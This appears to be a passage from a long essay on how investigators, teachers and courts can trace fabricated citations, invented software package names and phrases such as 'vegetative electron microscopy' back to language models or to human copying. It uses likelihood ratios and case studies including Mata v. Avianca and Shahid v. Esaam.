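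A checker can also miss a false reference if a database lists it. *HalluCitation Matters* describes a non-existent paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" that Google Scholar listed as a real publication. Any tool that relied on Google Scholar would have accepted it. Software that detects AI-written prose doesn't help, as Badalova and Mayr point out, because it doesn't check whether references exist.

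### What authors have said

Sometimes the authors can explain what happened. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him, but he didn't recognize the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. Brett Duane, one of the dental paper's authors, told Naddaf and Quill that it was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion". He said the authors had used ChatGPT to find possible references and checked them all, but this one had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the paper in March 2026.

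Duane's account confirms that, as it appeared, the reference combines a nearly correct title with a famous journal and a bad DOI. It also shows that a reference can be wrong in almost every detail and still correspond to a real work.

"AutoSciDACT", a NeurIPS paper, cited "Mineclip", supposedly by Mehdi Azabou, Micah Weber, Wenlin Ma and others. Its authors also responded to GPTZero, saying that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference, without saying what had generated it. They had meant to cite "Mine your own view", a real 2021 preprint by Azabou and different co-authors. Ansari had classed "Mineclip" as a total fabrication, which was reasonable given the printed reference. Only the authors' explanation shows that it was a badly garbled reference to a real paper, and the same could be true of others among the 66.

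Chris Graf, who is responsible for research integrity at Springer Nature, says that some authors have been able to document how such errors arose, for example through a translation tool. Such an author may have read a real work and cited it correctly before software garbled the reference. In that case, the author would still have chosen the source.

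## When separate users get the same error from a model

Two students who cite the same non-existent article about canals may never have seen each other's essays, because each could have asked the same chatbot for sources and received the same made-up reference. Before chatbots, such a coincidence would have been hard to believe. Textual critics guard against polygenesis, in which scribes make the same error independently, by relying on errors that two scribes were unlikely to make separately. That precaution fails here because a model can give many people an error that none of them would have made alone.

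### How a common model weakens the evidence of copying

Call the essays A and B, and suppose that A is the older one and contains the false article. A teacher finds the same article in B and wants to compare two explanations: B's author copied from A, or B's author got the article separately. Let t be the probability that copying carries the error over. It is less than 1 because someone who copies from an essay may leave out that footnote. Let p be the probability that B's author would end up with the same error without seeing A. The likelihood ratio is then

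$$\frac{P(\text{error in B} \mid \text{B copied A})}{P(\text{error in B} \mid \text{B got it separately})} = \frac{t}{p}$$

Strictly, the numerator should be slightly larger, since a student who copied other parts of A could still get the same article elsewhere. The difference hardly matters when p is small.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose t is 0.5 and, without chatbots, p is one in a million. The ratio is 0.5/0.000001 = 500,000. A teacher who had thought there was only a 1% chance of copying would now put the odds at about 5,000 to 1 in favor of it.

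Now suppose half of all students ask a chatbot for sources, and it gives this article one time in five. Then p is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the ratio falls to 5. The same teacher's 1% rises to just under 5%.

| What the teacher knows | p | t/p |
|---|---|---|
| B's author did not use a chatbot | 0.000001 | 500,000 |
| Half of students ask a chatbot, which gives the article one time in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 1,000 |
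| Half of students ask a chatbot, which gives the article one time in five | 0.1 | 5 |
| B's author asked a chatbot, which gives the article one time in five | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The article is still excellent evidence that B's author didn't make it up. A student who asks the chatbot is 0.2/0.000001 = 200,000 times as likely to end up with it as one who neither asks nor copies. But the teacher can't tell from the article alone whether B's author got it from the chatbot or from essay A.

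A trivial slip may be better evidence of copying than the invented article is, for example if both essays spell the invented author's name "Hargraeves" instead of "Hargreaves". Chatbots rarely misspell names, so two students who asked one separately would probably both have received the correct spelling, and p is again small for the misspelling.

A teacher can ask students whether they used a chatbot, but also needs to know how often the chatbot gives separate people the same false answer.

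### How often models choose the same falsehood

Models agree on false answers much more often than chance, at least when they choose from a short list. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models from four families write multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist and mark one of the four options as correct. Another model, or the same one in a new session, then answered each question with the options in a different order. Since the concepts were made up, nobody could know the answers, and random guessing would match the marked option 25% of the time.

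Excluding refusals, the models matched the question writer's answer 54% of the time. In a second version, the question writer first wrote a paragraph explaining the made-up concept and then based the question on it. The answering models never saw the paragraph, but they matched the writer's answer 86% of the time. On the questions without a paragraph, models matched most often when they answered their own questions or those of a closely related model.

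Part of this agreement comes from how models write test questions. In the second version, for most models, the marked answer was the longest option in over half of the questions they wrote. But someone who always chose the longest option would still score well below 86%, and three AI researchers who tried to guess the answers to 340 questions did much worse than the models. Most models from before ChatGPT, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored close to chance. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the newer models learned similar preferences from similar training data.

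Choosing the same option out of four is much easier than inventing the same title. One question in the study was about a message in an antique locket from a story nobody had written, and most people could guess the marked answer, "a secret code". The result therefore applies best to falsehoods with few alternatives. If two people write in their essays that an invented canal act raised tolls, they could easily have got this from separate chatbots, because the main alternative was that it lowered them.

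Tests on real subjects show the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

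Two lawyers can therefore make the same legal mistake after consulting chatbots from different companies. Better models may not prevent this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate.

### Invented package names

Software offers a stricter test because the model has to produce the false item itself. Programmers install ready-made pieces of code, called packages, by name from a public registry. Models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. Researchers can look up each name in the registry to see whether it's invented, then check whether two invented names match exactly.

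Spracklen and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, took 500 prompts that had led a model to invent a package name and ran each prompt ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back all ten times, 15% came back two to nine times, 3% came back once, and 39% never came back. The average chance of getting the same name again was therefore between 46% and 57%.

An investigator who finds a name that a model may have produced also wants to know whether the model would produce it again. Suppose two programmers gave one of these models the same prompt and got the same invented package name. If p is about 0.5 and t is also 0.5, the ratio is about 1, so the shared name is no evidence that one copied from the other. Programmers usually word their prompts differently, which would lower p, but the test didn't measure by how much. The models tested were also from 2024 or earlier.

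The same study found much less agreement between models, with 81% of the distinct invented names coming from only one model. Counting each name once makes shared errors look rarer than they are in practice, because the names that several models invent also tend to come up most often.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming prompts to five newer models from four companies. The models invented 2,282 distinct package names, and all five produced 104 of them. Those 104 were under 5% of the names but accounted for 42% of the times a model named a non-existent package (2,699 of 6,363). An invented name found in a program therefore has a fair chance of being one that any of the five models could have supplied.

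Churilov also measured the overlap between each pair of models, which is the number of names that both invented divided by the number that at least one invented. The overlap averaged 0.219. It was highest (0.342) for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had one of the lowest overlaps (0.176), so models from the same developer don't necessarily make the same errors.

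Churilov suggests two reasons why separate models invent the same name. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and every developer's training data includes those tutorials. Models also extend naming conventions to cases where they don't apply.

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) supports the idea that shared errors have shared causes. The study compared false package names that six models produced for the programming language Rust. Some were names of real parts of existing Rust code that a model had mistaken for separate packages. The most common was "thread", which occurred 1,086 times. The average overlap between models was about 0.44 for these mistaken names and about 0.16 for all other false names. Of the mistaken names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the others.

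"Thread" is an easy error to make with this material, just as a scribe can easily skip text between two similar words. The word is valid in the right context, so a model that has learned from other programming languages may use it in the wrong one. Even outside this group, 39% of the names that occurred more than ten times came from another programming language or system.

Models sometimes share an apparent error because it is correct, so when several agree on something that a database doesn't contain, the database may be wrong. An earlier version of Churilov's paper reported 127 package names that all five models had invented. The figure fell to 104 mainly because 26 of the earlier entries came from correct lines of code, in which a real package goes by a different name from its registry name.

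### Invented references

A reference has more parts than a package name, so two models are less likely to invent the same reference. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for important papers on about 100 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models had no web search and answered each request three times. Naser then searched three databases for the 69,557 references the models produced.

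Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Similarly, 28.6% of the titles that a model gave in only one of its three answers matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice.

These percentages show how often a shared title is real. An investigator with a false title needs to know how often false titles are shared, which also depends on how many titles are shared and how many are not. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 titles came from one model each and 200 from two models. At Naser's rates, 668 of the 800 and about 25 of the 200 would have no match. Only 25 of the 693 unmatched titles, or 4%, would then be shared, compared with 57% of the real ones. Models usually agree on a real paper because it occurs many times in their training data, which is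 not true of an invented paper.

Even so, one in eight of the titles that two models gave had no match, and so did about one in 23 of those that three or more gave. Some of these titles were probably real, because Naser counted any match scoring below 80 out of 100 as a failure, and an automated web search found that 71 of 75 references scoring between 65 and 79 were genuine. The true rate of shared inventions is therefore likely to be lower, though the study doesn't show by how much.

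A low average can also mislead someone who has already found a match. Suppose that a model answers a question with false article i with probability $r_i$. If one user has received a false article, the average chance that a second user will receive the same one is

$$\bar p = \frac{\sum_i r_i^2}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Imagine a chatbot that gives the same false article in 20% of its answers and a different false article, never repeated, in each of the rest. The average chance that a second answer repeats the article in the first is 0.2² = 0.04, and most of this chatbot's false articles would be good evidence of a connection if two essays shared them. But if a teacher finds the same article in two essays written separately, it must be the recurring one, for which p is 0.2. Falsehoods that turn up in several places are the ones models are most likely to repeat, so the teacher needs the rate for this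 particular article.

### Which errors identify a particular model

How strongly an error points to one model over another is measured by the first model's rate of making it divided by the second's. This ratio may be close to 1 for the package names that all five of Churilov's models invented. Those names suggest that somebody used a model, but they don't indicate which one.

The same is probably true of the most natural-looking false references. Every model trained on a field's literature builds them from much the same likely authors, venues and terms. If someone asks two chatbots for a source on canal tolls, both may name the leading historian of canals and the leading journal. They are less likely to give the article the same title, and even less likely to give it the same volume and page numbers.

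An arbitrary error can identify a model if the model makes it repeatedly. Suppose an investigator asks chatbots M and N for sources 100 times each, and M gives the false article 30 times while N never does. N's true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so M is at least about ten times as likely as N to give the false article. That would be good evidence for M, but if N has ten times as many users, the two could be about equally likely to have been the source. A chatbot that nobody tested could also be the source.

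Errors that one model makes consistently and others don't may be uncommon. The cause of a consistent error is often in the model's training data, and other developers may have trained on the same data. Related models are a particular problem. In Naser's study, most pairs of models had an overlap of 0.15 to 0.25 in the titles they cited, counting both real and false ones, but the overlap between GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano was 0.54.

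The kind of error is weaker evidence than the specific error. Naser classed some false references as "distant chimeras", which only loosely resemble any real work. They made up 37% of GPT-5-mini's unmatched references and 29% of GPT-5-nano's, but only 1–3% for nearly every other model. Even so, a distant chimera is only weak evidence that one of these two models produced it, because they also produced the fewest unmatched references, 1,173 out of 29,028. By Naser's figures, they produced about 370 of the roughly 1,360 distant chimeras, or 27%, even though all ten models received the same prompts. The other 73% came from the remaining eight models, which made many more errors overall.

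The number of false references in a bibliography can also help identify which model wrote it. Xu and colleagues found that the share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. A single false reference is therefore nearly seven times as likely from Hunyuan as from DeepSeek, if both received the same requests. A long list in which every reference is false would be much stronger evidence for Hunyuan, but a student who kept only the convincing entries would have removed that evidence.

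Naser also trained a program to recognize false references from their text alone. It used 27 features, such as title length and the number of authors. The false references had slightly fewer authors on average than the real ones (1.81 against 2.07), and 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones. Given a random false reference and a random real one, the program would rate the false one as more likely to be false 87.6% of the time.

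When Naser trained the program without one model's references and then tested it on them, the average score fell only to 83.4%. Most of what the program had learned was therefore common to several models and of little use for telling them apart. Scores ranged from 67.2% for Kimi K2.5 to 91.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

Relying on this program to detect chatbot use would be a mistake. Every reference in the data came from a model, including the real ones, so the program learned to separate a model's false references from its correct ones. Nobody tested it on references that people had garbled. A person who cites a paper from memory may also forget some of the authors, and the program might well rate that reference as suspicious.

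### Re-running the prompt

To test whether a model could have supplied a false reference, an investigator can ask it the author's likely question several times and check whether the answers include that reference.

If the model doesn't repeat the false reference when prompted again, this is weak evidence that it was not the source. In the test by Spracklen and colleagues, 39% of the invented names did not recur in ten attempts with the same model and prompt. If false references behave similarly, ten failed attempts multiply the odds that the model produced the reference by about 0.39. A teacher who had thought the model 80% likely to be the source should still think it 61% likely.

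More attempts reduce the chance of missing the error. If a chatbot gives the article 5% of the time, 20 attempts will miss it in 36% of cases, and it takes about 60 to bring that below 5%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes five answers from each of two models and compares all 25 pairs, because a single answer from each could easily give the wrong impression. The same procedure would work for two chatbots that two students say they used.

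The investigator rarely knows the exact prompt, and its wording can affect the model's errors. The models Naser tested gave false references more often when the prompt asked for "recent" papers than when it asked for "seminal" ones (74.1% against 55.0%). A student's earlier messages in the same chat can also change the answer, as can the hidden instructions that companies add to their chatbots.

Getting the reference back is much stronger evidence. Suppose a model returns its own inventions in 61% of such tests, but would return a reference that a person had made up only once in 1,000. Getting the reference back would then be 610 times as likely if the model had made it up as if a person had. The 1-in-1,000 figure is hypothetical, and it would be higher for an obvious combination of a famous author and a common title. The investigator has to turn off web search, or the chatbot may find the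 student's essay. The prompt also mustn't contain any part of the reference, since the model could fill in the rest.

A successful re-run makes it more likely that the article in the canal essays first came from a model. But it also means that p is larger than the teacher may have thought, so the shared article is weaker evidence that one student copied from the other.

All this assumes that the investigator is testing the same model the student used. Companies update their models often, and a new version can make quite different errors. In Naser's study, the share of false references fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini. It rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two versions of Anthropic's Haiku, and the newer version also had less in common with the other models. If an updated chatbot doesn't produce the reference, the investigator has learned almost nothing about the old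 one.

Reproducing the error with an updated model is also weaker evidence. The developer may have trained the new version on web pages that contain the student's essay, or on papers that had since repeated the reference, in which case the model would have learned the error from people. To rule this out, the investigator needs a model whose training data ends before the reference first appeared in public.

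Even a model's name doesn't reliably identify its version. During Churilov's tests in April 2026, the name "deepseek-chat" was supposed to refer to DeepSeek V3.2, but some responses from the same period identified the model as "deepseek-v4-flash". Churilov can't rule out that the model changed during the tests. Some companies offer versions with a fixed date in the name, which avoids this problem while those versions remain available. Models that anyone can download are better, because an investigator who has kept a copy can repeat the test years later.

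## Errors that reach an author through other people's texts

An author can pick up a chatbot's mistake without using a chatbot, by copying it from somebody who did. Some mistakes that look like a chatbot's are also older than chatbots. Investigators knew who had started bixonimania, the invented eye disease, and when. Nobody keeps such a record for accidental errors, but a few have left enough traces to reconstruct part of their route.

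### A ghost reference with 43 citations

In December 2025, the education researcher Ben Williamson came across a manuscript that cited his article "Education governance and datafication". He had never written it. He searched for the title and found a second version, as he recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026):

| | Version in the manuscript | Version he found online |
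|---|---|---|
| Authors | Williamson | Williamson and Piattoeva |
| Year | 2021 | 2022 |
| Journal | *European Educational Research Journal* | *Education and Information Technologies* |
| Volume and pages | 20(3), 279–296 | 27, 3515–3531 |

Williamson has published in the first journal and has written with Nelli Piattoeva, but neither article exists.

A nonexistent work credited to Williamson and Piattoeva had 43 citations on Google Scholar when the librarian Aaron Tay looked into it. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Tay thinks earlier language models are unlikely to be responsible. A person could have merged two papers, misremembered a title or copied a faulty bibliography. Williamson and Piattoeva published on related topics in 2019 and in a 2020 book chapter, and someone could have confused these works.

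Tay doesn't fully trust the dates, because the citing papers come from very poor sources. A paper published in 2019 could not give the volume and pages of a 2022 article, so if a paper dated 2019 contains the 2022 version of the reference, its date is false or someone has changed the text since. If the reference has an earlier year, an archived copy of the journal's website would be better evidence than the date printed on the paper.

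Models probably produced many versions of the reference separately. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* (2026) examines the reference using 137 papers and reports duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. If the rest all differ in some detail, most of these authors did not copy the reference exactly from one another. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's main example, by contrast, most of the misprints were exact repeats. People who copy a reference usually keep its volume and page numbers, whereas a model generating it again can easily produce the same title with different details. Models are also likely to generate this title, since education, governance and datafication are all subjects that Williamson writes about.

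The first version could still have been a person's mistake. The University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) presents Williamson's phantom article as an example of AI-hallucinated citations. That is reasonable for most of the recent versions, but would be wrong for the earliest one if the 2019 date is right. The models' versions may not come from a human error either, because a person and a model could each have come up with such an obvious title.

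The 2026 study also looked at ten AI-generated essays on datafication and school governance. Of their references, 9.2% were hallucinated, and one exactly matched the most common version of the ghost reference. An author could therefore have got the ghost reference from a chatbot, but the chatbot may not have made it up. A chatbot with web search could have found it in a paper that already cited it.

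### How Google Scholar lists a work that nobody wrote

Google Scholar extracts the references from the academic papers it collects and tries to match each one to a work in its index. When it finds no match, it can create a record for the missing work using details from the papers that cite it, with the label "[CITATION]" in front of the title. The record has no abstract and usually no link because Google Scholar has never had access to the work itself. Tay suspects that a work needs several citations before it gets a record.

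These records have a legitimate use for cited works that Google Scholar can't read, such as some printed books, or doesn't index as academic work, such as Tay's blog posts. But a record for an obscure book looks the same as a record for a book that doesn't exist. A researcher who searches for a non-existent title can find what looks like confirmation, as noted on the website Information Matters. The article credited to Williamson and Piattoeva would have passed the Google Scholar check that Zhao and colleagues used, because enough other papers cite it.

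OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which many academic search tools rely on, don't seem to create such records. Tay later tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that the tools had invented almost none of them.

Tay thinks the 43 citations probably have a mixture of causes. Some authors cited the Google Scholar record, and others copied the reference from another paper. Chatbots may have found it on a web page, or made up a slightly different version that Google Scholar counted as the same work. An investigator would have to open the citing papers and compare the details of the reference to tell these causes apart.

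Google blocks most automated access to Google Scholar, so a chatbot usually can't read the record there. But the details spread through reference managers and library systems. Some publishers put a link beside each reference to check whether the reader's library has the work. For a ghost reference, the link can lead to what looks like a real catalog record, with a button for requesting a copy.

If a page cites the ghost reference, a chatbot with web search can also take that as proof that the article exists, as the free version of ChatGPT did for Tay. The paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference and then described the article as fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. In the 2026 study, ChatGPT presented the article as genuine without web search and as non-existent with it. The answer depends on whether the search finds a page that repeats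 the error or one that corrects it, so a chatbot's confirmation adds no evidence beyond the page it found.

As a ghost reference spreads, it becomes weaker evidence against each new author who cites it. Suppose that chatbots invent the same false article for 4 out of every 10,000 authors writing about a subject. At first, every author who cites it got it from a chatbot. Once it appears in enough bibliographies and web pages, 5 more authors in every 10,000 copy it by hand, and 3 more get it from a chatbot that found it online. Of the 12 authors who now cite it, 7 (58%) got it from a chatbot, and the chatbot invented it for 4 (33%). These numbers are hypothetical, but both percentages certainly fall as the reference spreads.

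### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense phrase that resembles "scanning electron microscopy", a standard way of photographing very small structures. Retraction Watch reports that a Russian chemist spotted the phrase in a paper in 2022. By April 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025, *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*).

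Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent papers, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to the scan of a 1959 article printed in two columns. The word "vegetative", from a sentence about cell walls, is in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that reads straight across the page joins them. Snoswell and colleagues attribute the phrase to this fault in the scans of two papers from the 1950s, both published in *Bacteriological Reviews*.

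The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" also has a possible source in Persian, where the words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by a single dot. It appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019.

The two causes are independent, so this looks like polygenesis. Nothing shows that the Iranian authors had seen the faulty scans, and the translation mistake could have produced the same error without them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044* nevertheless describes the translation mistake as reinforcing the digitization error, as if one had built on the other.

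To find out when language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. BERT and GPT-2, released in 2018 and 2019, didn't produce it. GPT-3, from 2020, produced it consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In a test of a GPT-3.5 model, the 17 most likely completions were all "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The phrase could have entered Common Crawl through the scans, the Iranian papers or both.

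```
    1950s scans        Persian one-dot error
          \               /          \
           \             /            \
       models' training data      papers from Iran
                 |                     |
          chatbot's answer        human copying
                  \                  /
                     later papers
```

These tests show that the models had learned the phrase, but not how often a chatbot would put it in a paper. A snippet of the original paper is an unusually strong cue. Someone who asks a chatbot to describe their microscope images doesn't give it that cue, and "scanning electron microscopy" is far more common in the training data. A better test would count how often the phrase appears when the models write or translate a large number of ordinary methods sections.

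GPT-3 learned "vegetative electron microscopy" even though the phrase was presumably rare in its training data. Tay doubts that models learn ghost references from training data, because each one is so rare there, but rarity alone doesn't rule this out.

### An early paper and a late one

For the 2017 paper, the evidence strongly favors the Persian error. GPT-3 did not exist yet, and GPT-2, which came out two years later, failed to produce the phrase. The authors could in theory have found it in a garbled scan, but they would have had to take a strange term from an old paper about bacteria and use it for a technique they presumably knew well. The Persian explanation requires only one misplaced dot. If it is correct, the phrase should appear where the author meant "scanning", and when the publisher MDPI corrected another article, it changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy". Translation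 software may have contributed by correctly translating a mistyped word.

The phrase may not always have come from the authors, however. A Retraction Watch reader pointed to a 2020 paper with the phrase in its abstract, but it appeared only on the journal's website and not in the PDF, so whoever prepared the web page may have introduced it. A 2022 paper, since retracted, matched a Persian-language advertisement selling authorship, so the people named on it may not have written the text.

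A paper from February 2024 in *Industrial Crops and Products*, an Elsevier journal, is harder to judge because chatbots were in wide use by then and some had learned the phrase. But two of the authors are based in Iran. If 5% of papers in this field have an author there, a paper that got the phrase from a chatbot would have about a 5% chance of having one, since its authors could be almost anywhere. For a paper that got the phrase from the Persian error, the chance would be close to 100%. This favors the Persian error by about 20 to 1.

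The ratio would be lower if researchers in Iran rely on chatbots for their English more than others do. We also have to weigh it against how common each route had become by 2024, which nobody has measured. I still expect that the Persian error is the more likely source, either directly or through an earlier Iranian paper, but with much less confidence than for 2017. A chatbot might also have translated a Persian word that the authors had mistyped, so the mistake would be theirs even though they used a model.

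The misplaced dot explains the phrase only if the paper's images came from a scanning electron microscope. If they came from a transmission electron microscope, which sends the beam through the sample, the phrase must have another source. A late paper whose authors have no connection to Iran and cite none of the earlier papers would also be better evidence that the phrase came from a chatbot.

An Elsevier spokesperson at first defended the wording, saying that the editor accepted it as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was bacterial cellulose. Elsevier later issued a correction. Such a defense can help an error spread, because an author who looks the phrase up will find a publisher defending it. Some screening tools now treat the phrase as a possible sign of AI-generated text, which would be a false alarm for the 2017 paper.

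### From a lawyer's filing to a judge's order

Made-up court cases can pass from one document to another in the same way. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), decided by the Georgia Court of Appeals, a woman wanted to reopen her divorce. Her husband had notified her of the suit only through a published notice, and she argued that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The trial court turned her down in an order that cited two cases that don't exist.

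The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had already cited both of the order's false cases in her response to the petition. None of the seven cases in that response appears to exist. The order also "purports to have been prepared by" Lynch. American judges often sign orders drafted by one side's lawyer, so the false cases probably went from Lynch's response into her draft, which the judge then signed. Someone who read only the order might conclude that the judge had used a chatbot.

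The appeals court made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the cases in the order, because it doesn't decide disputed facts. Copying from Lynch's response would explain the overlap without any coincidence. It is improbable that the judge got the cases by asking a chatbot separately, because the chatbot would have had to give two of the cases in Lynch's response and no others. Even if a chatbot gave each of these cases to one user in ten, which is a generous estimate, it would give both to only one user in a hundred, assuming the two were independent.

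Lynch's brief on appeal cited neither of the two cases. Of its 15 citations, 11 were to cases that don't exist or have nothing to do with the point. Anyone who compared only the brief and the order would have found no shared error, even though Lynch wrote the brief and apparently drafted the order. So the absence of a shared error is poor evidence that two documents are unconnected.

Eleven days after the decision, a Georgia trial judge issued the Superior Court of Fulton County's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025). It applies to proposed orders as well as briefs, so it covers errors that could reach a judge's order through a party's draft.

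The opinion in *Shahid* is now itself a source of the false cases, because the court listed them by name in an appendix to document the problem. A lawyer who later cites one could have found it there through a careless search, or through a chatbot that drew on the page.

### A film from a style guide

In August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 418-page plan for its schools with at least 15 references to sources that don't exist. One reference was to a 2008 National Film Board film, *Schoolyard Games*, which the board says it never made. According to a CBC report excerpted in *Newfoundland's 10-year Education Action Plan Cites Sources That Don't Exist* (Price, 2025), the exact citation appears in a University of Victoria style guide. The guide uses made-up references to show students the correct format.

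Someone working on the plan may have used the guide's example as a template and forgotten to replace it. Authors have often made this mistake without a chatbot's help. Harzing's *The mystery of the phantom reference* describes a reference that the publisher Elsevier made up to illustrate its preferred format. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science, a large citation database, cited it. But a chatbot could also have introduced the film without inventing it, by reproducing it from its training data or finding the guide online.

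The education minister at first insisted that nobody had used AI to create the report, according to the local radio station VOCM. The two professors who led the work said they could only assume that the errors had happened within government. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reported that, after a change of government, the department described the false references as "generated by AI".

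The department was in a good position to know, so its statement is evidence that somebody used a chatbot. But the statement covers the references as a group, and a forgotten template would explain the film better than the others. If the film appears in the plan's reference list but not in its text, it is probably a leftover example. If the text relies on the film for a claim about schools, a person or program treated it as a real source, which makes it more likely that a chatbot was involved.

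### Working out which text came first

An error that was circulating before a model existed cannot have started with that model, although a particular author may still have picked it up from the model. If an error first appears after the model's release, it may still be a person's mistake.

When the dates are missing or unreliable, the details of the error can show who copied from whom. Suppose that three papers cite the same non-existent article on canals:

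| Paper | Author's name | Volume | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Hargreaves | 12 | 211–229 |
| Q | Hargraeves | 12 | 211–229 |
| R | Hargraeves | 12 | not given |

Q and R have the same misspelling, so they are probably connected. R also lacks the page numbers. The cited article does not exist, so Q's author could not have taken the reference from R and looked up the missing pages. R therefore probably comes from Q, or from another text with the same misspelling. This fits Maas's pattern for a copy, which repeats its source's error and adds one of its own.

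The misspelling doesn't show whether P or Q came first. Q's author may have misspelled the name when copying from P, or P's author may have corrected Q's spelling, since Hargreaves is a familiar surname. A chatbot that passed on Q's reference might correct it too. A chatbot asked to complete R's reference might also supply page numbers, but it would be unlikely to choose 211–229 unless it had found them in P or Q.

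Drafts or reliable dates could show whether P came before Q. If P is the oldest of the three, it is the most likely to have taken the article directly from a chatbot. Q and R could have taken it from P without the use of a chatbot.

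## How courts and editors infer model use from a false citation

A judge who finds a made-up case in a brief can order the lawyer to explain where it came from. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York case that made the problem widely known, lawyers in a personal injury suit against an airline admitted that ChatGPT was the source of at least six non-existent decisions they had cited. When the court had asked for copies, they had submitted what looked like the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but these lawyers hadn't checked its output.

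Unless a lawyer makes an admission like that, a court has to rely on the false citation, the rest of the filing and the lawyer's excuses to decide whether AI was used.

### Ruling out everything except AI

In April 2026, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein of the same federal court fined a lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, $2,500 over two briefs in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*. He had ordered her to describe in detail how she drafted them, but she never said where the false cases came from. He concluded that she had used AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reprints much of his reasoning, which comes down to this:

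1. Some of the cited cases can't be found at all, or aren't where Lindsay said they were and have nothing to do with her point. Typographical errors don't explain these.
2. There is no evidence that an established legal research platform supplied them.
3. That leaves a person who knowingly made them up, or an AI system.
4. Lindsay says that nobody helped her.
5. Lindsay therefore used an AI program that generated the citations, and she failed to check them.

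Gorenstein was right to begin by setting aside the kinds of mistakes lawyers made long before chatbots: real cases with a wrong volume or page number, correct citations with a wrong case name, and real cases on the right topic that Lindsay had misdescribed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, report that an AI checker found more than ten citation typos in appeal briefs from before language models. One brief had "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659". A lawyer who claims to have made a typo like that can usually produce the real case they meant. The remaining kinds of errors were less common before chatbots. A lawyer with muddled notes might still attach one real case to the wrong point, but that is a less likely explanation for the eleven inaccurate citations Lindsay acknowledged.

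The claim about research platforms is weaker. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Those rates include answers that misstate real law, so invented cases must be rarer, but we can't assume these tools never produce them. Lindsay eventually suggested that the AI features of the research service Lexis might be responsible, though she gave no details. If she was right, an AI program still generated the citations, though her use of a respectable product instead of a public chatbot might affect how much we blame her. An ordinary database search would be a real alternative explanation, but it could return a false case only if one had got into the database, for example through a judge's opinion that repeats it.

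The biggest gap is in the claim that only two explanations remain. A lawyer can copy a fake case from an older document without knowing that it is fake. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) uses its title term for fake cases that gain credibility by passing through real legal documents, as they apparently did on the way to the judge's order in *Shahid v. Esaam*. A lawyer can also rely on somebody who used AI. In *Al-Haroun*, one of two English cases covered by the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a solicitor filed a witness statement with non-existent authorities taken from his client's research. The client admitted using AI tools. AI was therefore involved, but anyone who had concluded from the fake cases that the solicitor had used a chatbot would have been wrong.

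Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge's order that cited a non-existent appeal decision and misidentified the parties. The court said a law clerk had used an AI tool.

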